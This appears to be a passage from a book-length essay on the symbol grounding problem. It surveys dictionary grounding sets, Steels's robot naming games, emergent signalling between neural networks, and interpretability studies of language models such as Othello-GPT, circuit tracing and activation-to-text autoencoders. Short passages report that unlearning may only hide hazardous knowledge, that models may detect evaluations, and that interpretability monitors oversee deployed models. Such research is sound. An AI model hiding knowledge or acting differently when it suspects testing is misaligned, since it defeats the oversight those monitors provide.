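Harnad and his colleagues have tried to calculate how many words would be enough, using the kind of dictionary that he had imagined someone trying to learn from. They treat it as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word that it helps to define. They leave out a small set of words such as "the" and "not", whose role is mainly grammatical. The following dictionary has six words:

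- **hard:** not soft
- **soft:** not hard
- **move:** not stop
- **stop:** not move
- **wall:** a hard thing that makes you stop
- **cushion:** a soft wall

We first remove any word that no other word's definition uses, and repeat this until no such words remain. We remove "cushion" first and then "wall", which only the definition of "cushion" used. Harnad and his colleagues call the remaining four words the Kernel. Anyone who knows them can learn the other words from their definitions.

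A learner can manage with fewer words. A *grounding set* is a set of words from which someone could learn all the others by definition alone. It must include at least one word from every loop, such as the one between "hard" and "soft", because each word in a loop is defined using another word in it. One word from each loop is also enough. If a learner who knew those words got stuck, every unknown word would have another unknown word in its definition. Because the dictionary is finite, following these unknown words from one to the next would eventually lead back to a word already visited. That would make a loop with no known word in it, but the learner knows a word from every loop. In our example, "hard" and "move" are enough, and so are "soft" and "stop". A robot that could already use "hard" and "move" could learn the other four words from their definitions.

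Finding the smallest grounding set is easy for six words but can be very hard for a whole dictionary, because the loops overlap and no known method is fast for every large network. Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues, in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), found that the Kernel makes up about 10% of a full-sized dictionary and the smallest grounding sets about 1%, or 5,000 and 500 words in a dictionary of 50,000. Picard, Lord and colleagues, in *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), also put the Kernel at about 10%, but the smallest grounding sets at roughly half the Kernel, or 2,500 words. The exact size of the smallest grounding sets is therefore uncertain, but both estimates are a small fraction of the dictionary.

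There is no single list of these words, because a Kernel contains a huge number of different smallest sets. Each set includes some words from the Core, a large group of words that all lead to one another through definitions, and some from the small groups around it. On average, Kernel words are more common than the dictionary's other words, and people learn them younger. Both differences are largest for Core words. This fits the idea that children learn such words from experience and use them to understand others, but we would expect the same pattern however children learn, because dictionary writers try to explain words in more familiar terms.

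The calculation also suggests how a blind person could learn colour words without experiencing colour directly. If a dictionary defines "red" as the colour of blood, every loop that includes "red" may also include a word that a blind person can learn by touch or hearing. Unless some loop consists entirely of colour words, there is a grounding set without any colour words.

All this depends on the doubtful assumption that a definition gives a learner the whole meaning of a word. Our definition of "wall", for example, also fits a locked door. The calculation also doesn't show what gives the words in a grounding set their meaning, because it would produce the same 500 words whether people learned them by touch, by conversation or in some other way.

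## Experiments with robots and agents that develop their own signals

The words in a grounding set can't get their meaning from definitions, so they must get it some other way. In the 1990s Luc Steels, an AI researcher in Brussels and Paris, began building robots that invent words by playing simple games with one another. Nobody gives the robots a vocabulary, so any meaning their words have should come from how the robots use them.

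### The Talking Heads

*Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, by Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, describes Steels's best-known experiment, the Talking Heads, which began in 1999. Two swivelling cameras point at a white board with coloured shapes stuck on it. Software agents take turns controlling the cameras and travel over the internet between sites in cities such as Paris, Brussels and Tokyo. Each agent starts with no words or categories. It picks out the shapes in the camera image and measures the colour, brightness, position, size and form of each one.

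In each game, one agent is the speaker and another is the hearer:

1. The speaker chooses one shape as the topic.
2. It looks for a category that fits the topic and none of the other shapes, such as being on the left. If it has no such category, it makes one by dividing a range of measurements more finely.
3. It says the word it has linked most strongly to that category, or invents a random word if it has none.
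4. The hearer guesses the topic and points its camera at that shape.
5. The game succeeds if the hearer has pointed at the topic. If not, the speaker points at it, and the hearer stores a guess about what the word meant.

After a successful game, both agents raise the score of the word-meaning link they used and lower the scores of competing links. After a failed game, they lower the score of the link they used. The agents therefore use successful words more, which makes those words succeed even more often. After 90,000 games, "wogglesplat" had overtaken all competing words for one meaning.

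A population that grew to nearly 2,000 agents played 400,000 games in four months. The agents created 8,000 words and 500 concepts, and settled on about 100 basic words for concepts like left, green and large. Feedback was essential at the start. In a simulation with ten meanings, 20 agents formed no shared vocabulary while pointing was very unreliable. They formed one when pointing improved, and kept it when pointing got worse again.

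For a long time, "bozopite" had two meanings, large area and large width. Shapes with a large area are usually wide too, so an agent that meant one could play successfully with an agent that meant the other. The agents settled on one meaning only after they had seen enough shapes that were, for example, tall but narrow. Armstrong's example of black cats and white dogs also called for cases in which the two properties don't occur together. The agents' success in the games would not have revealed the disagreement, but Steels and colleagues could follow it because they had chosen what the agents measure and could look up whether an agent had linked the word to area or to width.

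In a later experiment, 20 agents played a similar game with colour samples on a table. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) explains that each agent's colour categories are regions around stored examples. "Red" would pick out a sample if it were the only one inside that category's region. The agents invented words like "wabado" and "bolima", and adjusted both their words and their categories after each game. They came to succeed in almost every game, and their categories became more alike. Agents that only had to tell colours apart, without naming them, also succeeded, but their categories differed much more from one agent to another.

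### Whether Steels solved the grounding problem

Steels concluded, as his title says, that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. He compared his agents with two earlier kinds of machine. In the early 1970s, a robot called Shakey could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid, but its designers had worked out in advance how it should recognise a pyramid and what should count as big. Later robots learned such categories from examples, but people still chose the examples and supplied the words. Steels argued that the agents in his own experiments produced both the categories and the words.

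The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi had already proposed a strict test for such claims in 2005. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, call it the zero semantical commitment condition. It allows a machine to have sensors, memory and ways of learning, but it rules out two things:

- **Innatism:** the machine may not start with anything that already has meaning.
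- **Externalism:** nobody who already has meanings may supply them to the machine.

Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposals, including Harnad's, and found that all failed. One, by Paul Vogt, relied on a guessing game that he and Steels had developed. They objected that such a game only spreads meanings that the robots' symbols must already have. In their view, it is like giving Harnad's Chinese dictionary to more people. The objection may hold for the naming stage of the game, but the comparison doesn't fit Steels's agents. People who have only the dictionary never see a horse, whereas these agents form categories from camera images, and a guess fails if the hearer points at the wrong shape.

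Müller (2015) raises a better objection in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, asking who a successful game is a success for. The programmers decided that the agents would try to draw attention to shapes. They also gave the Talking Heads agents identical sensors, scripts for taking turns and a perfect ability to recognise each other's words. The vocabulary wasn't entirely the agents' own either, because people could teach them words through a website. Steels had already listed the origin of the games themselves as an open question in *Evolving grounded communication for robots*.

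Whether the agents meet the condition depends mainly on whether a goal counts as a supplied meaning. Taddeo and Floridi seem to think it does, since they rejected another system partly because its programmer had set its goals and rewards. Steels's agents fail by that standard. But the rule for success requires only that the hearer point at the speaker's topic. It doesn't specify colour or width, and it would be the same if the agents had to tell shapes apart by smell. The programmers supplied a standard of correctness and left the agents to develop the contents, as with the evolved floor robot.

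Taddeo and Floridi (2007), in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, try to do without goals. One part of their proposed machine acts, and each kind of action puts that part into a particular internal state. A second part attaches an arbitrary symbol to the state, and that state becomes the symbol's first meaning. In our floor robot, a symbol attached to the state it is in when it turns would mean something like "turning", whatever had made it turn. This avoids supplying a meaning, but it also can't account for error, because an action performed at random or by mistake would ground its symbol just as well.

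Taddeo and Floridi then appeal to evolution to explain how the machines learn to use their symbols consistently. In a simulated environment, machines that keep stable links between symbols and states can get more energy and so multiply. They argue that nobody outside the simulation directs this selection, because it happens through each machine's interactions with its environment. But somebody still has to decide what the simulated environment rewards. In 2005, Taddeo and Floridi had rejected an appeal to artificial evolution because the programmer chooses what counts as fitness.

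Müller argues that their machine faces a dilemma. If it has no goals, nothing it does is better or worse, and it has no more meaning than a sunflower turning towards the sun. If it has goals, it breaks the condition. He adds that the condition seems to rule out how a species could develop meaning, since evolution gives animals innate resources. This is a good reason to think the condition is too strict, so failing it is not much of a criticism of Steels's robots. Müller isn't persuaded by Steels either, and points out that a model of lactation doesn't produce milk. But like Searle's answer to the robot reply, this objection counts more against understanding than against content.

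### Neural agents that could also play with noise

It is harder to find out what a signal is about when the agents are neural networks, because nobody has labelled their internal states "area" or "width". In 2017 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues trained two networks to play a guessing game with photographs. In *How agents see things* (2018), Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the experiment and examined the networks' internal states.

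Both networks receive two pictures of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender is told which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver gets the pictures in random order and has to choose the target. If it chooses correctly, both networks receive a reward of 1, and training makes rewarded choices more likely. In a second version, the receiver gets different pictures of the same two kinds, such as another beaver and another bayonet. Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced this version to encourage the networks to name kinds of thing.

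The pictures came from 463 categories. The networks received each picture as 4,096 numbers instead of pixels. A separate network, already trained to sort photographs into categories, produced these numbers. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that studies of this kind usually rely on such fixed networks, and so can't show much about how agents come to perceive things. Using such a network also breaks Taddeo and Floridi's condition, since the categories came from people. But it should have made naming the objects easier, because the input already contained information about the categories.

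Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the trained networks on pairs of random noise, which they had never met in training. These are the scores for the best training run of each version, where guessing would give 50%:

| Trained on | Tested on same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

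This could happen with a simple rule. Suppose the networks reduce each picture to a single number, and the sender sends A if the target has the higher number and B if it has the lower one. If a beaver scores 0.7, a bayonet 0.4 and a telephone 0.9, the sender sends A for the beaver when it appears with the bayonet and B when it appears with the telephone. The receiver always finds the target, even though A doesn't mean "beaver". The rule works equally well for noise, since two random numbers are almost never equal. If beavers usually score higher than bayonets, it also works fairly often when the two networks get different pictures. The real networks may use a more complicated rule, but the game doesn't require one, because it rewards them for choosing the target, not for describing it.

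Success with noise isn't conclusive by itself, because two people who know what "beaver" means could also agree on which of two inkblots looks more like a beaver. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore also compared how the networks represent the pictures. They measured how similar each pair of pictures is in the input, in the sender and in the receiver, and then correlated the results. In successful runs with the same pictures, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated almost perfectly (0.98), but each correlated much less with the input's (0.33). The similarities that the two networks shared were not those that the categories would suggest. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

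In another test, Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two noise images was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of the pairs, which they took as evidence that the sender compares the two images rather than describing the target alone. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a sender with a fixed name for every image would also change its symbol, unless both images had the same name. A better test would keep the target and replace the other image, since a sender with fixed names should then use the same symbol.

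Their conclusion that the networks don't capture the objects' conceptual properties at all is probably too strong. To score 83% with different pictures, the networks must have used something that pictures of the same kind of thing tend to share. Pictures from the same category were also more alike in the sender than the average pair, though less so than in the input. So the signals carried some information about the categories, as the floor robot's bit carries information about walls. But the scores in the game couldn't show that the signals named the categories, and the closer tests suggest they didn't.

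### Whether receivers understand the parts of a signal

Each signal in that game was a single symbol, whereas human languages combine words. Cangelosi suggests in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* that the step between signs linked to things and symbols linked to one another needs the most research. This step raises the question of whether a receiver that responds correctly to a compound signal understands its parts.

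In *Compositional understanding in signaling games*, Freeborn (2025) examines a game with two senders and one receiver. A professor is equally likely to wear a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender says "dress" or "suit", the other says "red" or "blue", and all three players earn a reward if the receiver identifies the outfit. In the standard model, the receiver keeps a separate record of which responses have earned rewards for each of the four pairs of words, and it can learn to respond perfectly.

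To find out whether such a receiver understands "dress", LaCroix proposed replacing one of the other words. Suppose the second sender begins to say "rouge" instead of "red", and the receiver doesn't know the new word. Before the change, every message picks out one outfit from four, which is 2 bits of information. Afterwards, half the messages contain "rouge":

- If the receiver understands "dress" and "suit" separately, a message with "rouge" still narrows four outfits down to two, which is 1 bit. The average falls to ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits.
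- If it understands only whole pairs, a message with "rouge" tells it nothing. The average falls to ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 bit.

In Freeborn's simulation, the standard receiver lost almost a whole bit. It had treated "red dress" as one long word.

Freeborn offers two receivers that do better. The first keeps a record for each word. After long practice, its record for "dress" is divided equally between the red dress and the blue dress, and its record for "red" between the red dress and the red suit. If it simply added the two records and chose in proportion, it would pick the red dress only half the time. So it applies a function called softmax, which gives each option *j* with score *x<sub>j</sub>* the probability

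exp(*x<sub>j</sub>*/*T*) / Σ exp(*x<sub>i</sub>*/*T*)

The lower *T* is, the more probability the function gives to the highest-scoring option. With scores of ½, ¼, ¼ and 0 and a *T* of 0.05, the receiver picks the red dress about 99% of the time. This receiver lost only about half a bit when "rouge" replaced "red".

The second receiver keeps records for single words and for pairs. It lost about half a bit if it treated a new word as having no bearing on what it had learned about the others, but almost a whole bit if it treated every message with a new word as entirely new. Both versions respond to the four familiar messages exactly as the standard receiver does once it has learned the game, so the difference shows only when a message contains an unfamiliar word.

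One might object that Freeborn has built the solution into the receivers. He replies that they are just more general learners, which could learn "or" as easily as "and". That is reasonable for the second receiver, but the first assumes that each word contributes the same amount whatever the other word is. It therefore could not learn a code in which two matching words call for one response and two different words call for another. People don't seem to have the standard receiver's problem. In experiments Freeborn cites, they quickly learned to use the parts of invented signals to interpret new combinations.

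The replacement test shows whether "dress" has a role of its own, but not whether it is about dresses. Freeborn's model contains only numbered states and acts, and the clothes are his illustration. The four states could equally be a wall or a sofa on a floor robot's left or right. To find out what a part of a signal refers to, we also have to change the things it might refer to, as the test with tall, narrow shapes did for "bozopite".

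## Experiments on the internal states of language models

Nobody chooses what the numbers inside a language model stand for, as Steels chose what his agents measure, so researchers have to find out afterwards with probes and interventions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, made a definition out of this practice and added a requirement about error. On her account, a pattern of activity represents a property Z of the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, if it meets three conditions:

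- **Information:** the activity carries information about Z.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activity can, at least in principle, get Z wrong.

Suppose our floor robot also copies the state of its bumper into a second memory cell, a log that no other part of the program reads. A probe would predict the bumper's state equally well from either cell. But flipping the original bit from 0 to 1 makes the robot back up and turn, while flipping the log doesn't change the robot's behavior. Only the original bit meets the second condition.

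The third condition is harder to test. If we flip the bit in an empty hangar, the robot backs away even though nothing is there. This is misrepresentation if the bit means "bumper pressed" or "obstacle ahead", but not if it means "turn". We therefore need some idea of what a state means before we can say that an intervention on it has produced an error.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to Harding's first two and drops the third. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. The 2025 paper argues that neither explains anything by itself, so a test for whether a state represents at all needn't look for errors. That is a reasonable answer to whether a state represents, but it leaves open what the state represents.

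### What a probe measures

Researchers train a probe on activity recorded from one layer of a network over many inputs. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that this amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activity and the property they care about. Armstrong's definition of a symbol uses the same quantity, so probe results can't support reading a state as "obstacle ahead" rather than "bumper pressed" either.

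A probe can also do processing that we then attribute to the network. The signal leaving the eye contains information about which object a person is looking at, but Baker and colleagues point out that the brain must process the signal further to make that information explicit. A powerful enough probe could do this kind of processing itself. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. They also compare the network with an untrained one.

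Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained small language models on Wikipedia articles, froze the layers, and tested whether a probe could find out who did what to whom. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the probe should pick out "the dog". With the largest model, the probe's answers scored 44.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. The same probe scored 26.1 on layers that had never been trained, so training on text had made these roles easier for the probe to find. Retraining the whole model on the task raised the score to 65.8.

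They also found neurons that respond selectively to the agent, the person or thing that acts. Switching these neurons off made the small models do worse, but in the large models the same kind of neuron interfered with the task. So a neuron can carry information about agents that the network would do better without. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already found that networks encode properties of sentences that their task doesn't require, even properties that the experimenters had distributed at random in the data.

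Conversely, a network may still contain information that it no longer uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment to combine probes with interventions used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in millions of games of random legal play. They gave it no board or rules, only the moves of each game as a list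 of symbols, with a different symbol for each square that a player can move to.

After training, only about one in 10,000 of the network's top predictions was an illegal move. It did almost as well on games with an opening that Li and colleagues had left out of the training data, so it hadn't simply memorised games. They then trained a probe to classify each square as black, white or empty. It misclassified about 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network misclassified about a quarter.

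To find out whether the network used this information, they edited it. Suppose Black opens by playing D3:

1. There are now black discs on D3, D4, D5 and E4, and a white one on E5. White can legally play C3, C5 or E3.
2. We adjust the network's activity until the probe reads D5 as white, and change nothing else about the board.
3. We let the network finish its calculation and look at which moves it now favours.
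4. If it uses the edited board, it should drop C5, where there is no longer anything to trap, and add D2 and F3. On those squares White could now trap discs between the new disc and D5.

No game can reach the edited position after one move, so if the network's predictions still fit that position, the network can't have looked the answer up. Li and colleagues made such edits in 1,000 positions. The edits reduced the average difference between the network's predictions and the legal moves on the altered board from about 2.7 squares to 0.12. The difference was even smaller for boards that no legal game could produce.

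Kenneth Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe to read the board from the internal state of a network trained to predict Othello moves. Linear probes had got about a fifth of the squares wrong, and in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found out why. The network predicts both players' moves, and it codes each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next. A black disc on D5 is "yours" when White is about to move and "mine" a turn later. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine the state with whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't do that. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99% of the time. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's moves by adding one of these directions to its activity.

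On White's turn, "black disc on D5" and "opponent's disc on D5" describe the state equally well, and no edit on that turn could distinguish them. Comparing one turn with the next can, just as tall, narrow shapes distinguished the two meanings of "bozopite". The experiments therefore settled this question about content in favour of "opponent's disc on D5", which Li and colleagues hadn't thought to test.

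Othello-GPT arguably meets all of Harding's conditions. Its activity carries information about the board, its moves depend on that information, and after an edit it makes moves that are legal on the edited board, even though that board doesn't match the game. But the experiments can't show that the state for D5 is about D5. Rotating an Othello board by half a turn, or reflecting it in either long diagonal, leaves the rules and the starting position unchanged. Under random legal play, a game is also exactly as likely as its rotated or reflected copy. There are therefore four ways to match the network's squares to those of a wooden board, and its play fits all four equally well. We call one of its states "D5" because Li and colleagues used the corresponding symbol to stand for that square.

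### From Dallas to Austin

Othello-GPT was small, and the researchers knew in advance which board to look for. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following a full-sized language model's steps without knowing them beforehand. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

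Individual neurons in the model often respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for parts of the network that does the same job with about 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, and calculated how much each active feature contributes to the others. In the resulting diagram, the features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", a word that the prompt doesn't contain. These combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The "Dallas" features also contribute to "Austin" directly, but more weakly.

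They tested the diagram by suppressing the "Texas" features in the original model and inserting features that they had recorded from other prompts:

| In place of "Texas" | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| (no change) | Austin |
| California | Sacramento |
| Georgia | Atlanta |
| British Columbia | Victoria |
| China | Beijing |

This is good evidence of an intermediate state with the role we would expect of a thought about Texas. The rest of the network looks up the capital of whatever is put in its place. A giant lookup table would have no such intermediate state. But Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

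The researchers, not the model, supplied the label "Texas". Quigley and Maynard (2026) argue in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* that an interpretation supplied by the person running a test is part of the measuring instrument. Agreement with it may show only that the system fits the meanings an analyst assigned, whether or not they capture the system's own content. The experiment traced a path from the word "Dallas" to the word "Austin". The state in the middle might be about Texas, or about which words go with the word "Texas", and both descriptions predict every row of the table.

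### Colour, space and time

Earlier experiments had looked at whether a whole family of states resembled a part of the world. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the arrangement of colour words in language models with the arrangement of colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Although the models had learned only from text, words with similar vectors tended to name similar-looking colours, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

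Like blind people's similarity judgements, this doesn't show that "red" is connected to the colour red. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tried to supply that connection by giving GPT-3 a few dozen colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for those colours. They then asked it to name further codes. The largest version could often do so, even for shades unlike its examples. It could also do so when they rotated all the codes through the colour space, so that "red" was paired with the code for some other colour. It failed when they matched names and codes at random.

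These results fit Sloman's idea of tethering well. The model had learned how colours are related, and a few examples were enough to connect the whole system of colours to a set of codes. But it learned the wrong connection about as easily as the right one, so the relations it had already learned can't have been what made "red" refer to red.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that the Llama 2 models contain something like a map. They fed in the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the probes accounted for about 91% of the variation in the positions of places around the world, though they did much worse within New York City. Similar probes estimated when historical figures died and when songs and films came out.

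Most of the evidence was of Harding's first kind, which shows only that a state carries information. Texts often mention neighbouring towns together, so a model that learns which names go together will acquire information about distance whether or not it uses a map. A probe with the right weights can then turn this information into coordinates.

### Why different models resemble one another

If the structure comes from the world, models trained separately should learn much the same structure. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues tested this with embeddings, the vectors that some models produce to summarise a text. Two models give the same text very different vectors, and converting one model's vectors into the other's normally requires texts that both have processed.

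Jha and colleagues used no such texts. Their program, vec2vec, received two separate collections of vectors, one from each model, and had to find a translation that met these requirements:

- As a collection, the translated vectors look just like real ones from the other model.
- Translating a vector there and back returns roughly the original.
- Texts that were close together before translation remain close together.

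For some pairs of models, the similarity between a translated vector and the true one was as high as 0.92, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. A problem for Block's theory is that several ways of matching two people's symbols by their links alone might fit equally well. But the space of everything people write about is much less regular than the ring of seasons, and for these models one matching evidently fitted far better than the rest.

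Researchers disagree about why models come to resemble one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that the better a language model predicts text, the more closely the similarities it computes between captions match those an image model computes between the corresponding pictures. But the best match scored only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Models also have similar designs and learn from overlapping parts of the internet, which could explain some of the resemblance. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that larger networks tend to score higher on such measures whatever they have learned. After they corrected for this, models still matched in which items are neighbours, but most of the match in overall structure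 disappeared.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reconsiders the hypothesis in light of Fodor's disjunction problem, which convergence doesn't help with. Two models that respond to foxes at dusk as they do to dogs are equally similar whether their states mean "dog" and both mistake the foxes for dogs, or their states mean "dog or fox" and both are correct.

Shared structure narrows the choice of reference if we already know what one of the models' states refer to. We can check what causes an image model's states, and photographs of dogs produce some of them. If a language model's states match those of the image model, we can use the image model to interpret them. Without such a starting point, the permutation argument still applies, because we could rearrange what both models' states refer to without changing how the models resemble each other.

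### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict part of the world very well without having the structure that we would use to explain it. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. Given a planet's past positions, it predicted the next ones almost perfectly. Astronomers could do the same after Johannes Kepler had described the shapes of orbits, but Isaac Newton explained them by a force between any two bodies:

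*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had found anything like this law. They trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, reasoning that a network already organised around forces would quickly learn to do so in general. Its predictions were poor, and when they searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems.

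In a test of the same approach on Othello, networks that had learned to predict legal moves were trained a little further to report the board. When they got the board wrong, the wrong board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The networks seemed to group positions by their legal next moves, and to give less weight to differences between boards that didn't affect those moves.

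These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that a probe trained on many labelled examples can find the board in the network's internal state, and that changing this representation changes the moves. Vafa and colleagues measured what a network most readily learns from a few examples, which depends on how it organises its information as well as on whether the information is there. Their orbit model was also trained only on orbits, so the result is little evidence of what a general language model knows about physics. But it does weaken the inference from a model's success to what its internal states mean. A signal's success supports reading it as "obstacle ahead" rather than "bumper pressed" only when the difference affects the outcome, and for predicting a planet's next position, representing the force adds nothing to a good description of the orbit.

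### Symbols in vectors

The methods of 2026 go beyond looking for one piece of information at a time. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how a vector could keep track of who does what. If a network simply added a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. They tested whether networks instead pair each word with its position in the sentence, using the formula

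*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Each *f*ᵢ is a vector for a word and each *r*ᵢ a vector for a position, such as subject or object. ⊗ multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the position's vector, so "cats" as subject and "cats" as object give different results. *W* and *b* stretch and shift the total to fit the network's arrangement. McCoy and colleagues replaced the internal states of several networks, including large language models, with states calculated from this formula, and the networks behaved almost as before. The formula also worked for combinations they hadn't used to fit it, such as "scientist" as a subject.

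They then used it to edit a language model's state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject to the object. The model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is stronger evidence than LaCroix's test of a receiver with an unknown word, because the edit moves one part without changing the part itself. Gubelmann said this kind of finding would make him reconsider his view that language models contain no symbols to ground. Not every network passes such tests. The agent in Quigley and Maynard's toy grid world interpreted single words accurately but failed on a combination it hadn't met, even though applying the rule to its own interpretations would have given the right answer.

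Some researchers have gone back to studying single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. One neuron responds to text about the Titanic. It also seemed to have unrelated functions, until he noticed that it was often active when the next word was going to be "boat". The tool for labelling neurons had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Judged by its causes, the neuron describes a topic, but judged by its effects, it directs the model towards a word, so it is a natural candidate for one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

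Other tools rely on a state's effects from the start. The Jacobian lens interprets a state by estimating how small changes to it would affect the model's later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens so that it more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

### Turning activity into text

Researchers using a probe have to decide beforehand what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of networks to avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first network receives a vector from inside a language model and describes it in English. The second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the best versions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors.

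This reward does not require the descriptions to be true. If the first network swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse", the second could learn to decode the swapped words, and the reconstruction would be just as good. The permutation argument is therefore a practical engineering problem here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deal with it by first training both networks on summaries of real texts, then penalising changes that would make the descriptions drift. The link between a state and an English word therefore comes partly from people and models that already used English in the ordinary way.

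Researchers tested descriptions of a model's internal states by editing the descriptions and changing the states to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house", converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's state. In many attempts, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

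Another case looks like an error that nobody planted. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. If the state means "this user's first language is Russian", it was false, and it explains the failure in the way Harding requires. But training rewarded replies in Russian whoever the user was. If a state's meaning depends on what training selected for, this one could equally mean "reply in Russian", in which case the model was doing what it had learned to do.

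The descriptions usually get the general theme right but are often wrong in detail. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, one may name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. A claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. Mistakes about a passage are easy to catch by checking the passage, but it is harder to check a description of the model as suspecting that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they have no independent access to what a model believes. They can only show that such descriptions are more common in tests than in real conversations, and less common when they rewrite a test to be more realistic. A state that meant "this text looks artificial" would give the same results.

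Anthropic uses such tools anyway, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the company's interpretability team had shifted from seeking a full account of how networks work, which had proved difficult, to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The team was having more success translating activity into text, and monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models now rely on this method. Lindsey doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

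### What an intervention measures

A state's functional role consists of its causes and its effects. Interventions measure the effects directly, while probes and the texts that activate a feature provide information about the causes. Interventions can reveal links that observation alone would miss. But a strong enough edit may push a network into a condition it never enters by itself, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of the state's normal role.

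Concluding from the role of the "Texas" features that they refer to Texas requires an assumption that the experiment doesn't test. A causal theorist could assume that they refer to Texas because Texas caused people to write about it and their writing shaped the features. Someone who relies on selection would have to show that training kept the features because they helped with questions about Texas. Someone who defines reference by success would have to decide whether success means a true answer or only a well-predicted word.

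With the floor robot, we can change the room as well as the bit. We can jam the bumper with grit while the floor is clear and see that the robot wastes its time. With a language model, researchers usually change only the text or the state. If Texas moved its capital to Houston after a model was trained, the model would still answer "Austin", and swapping in "California" would still produce "Sacramento". Every intervention would give the same result, but "Austin" would now be false.

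## The dispute over whether language models mean or refer

Anyone who calls that answer false assumes that the model's word "Austin" refers to Austin. If the word refers to nothing, the answer was never true and did not become false when the capital moved.

Some people in this dispute are asking whether the words a model produces have meaning, and others are asking about the internal states that lead to those words. Either could have meaning without the other. A photocopier produces meaningful sentences without having any state about what they describe, while the floor robot may have a state that means "obstacle ahead" but never produces a word. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

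### The postage stamp

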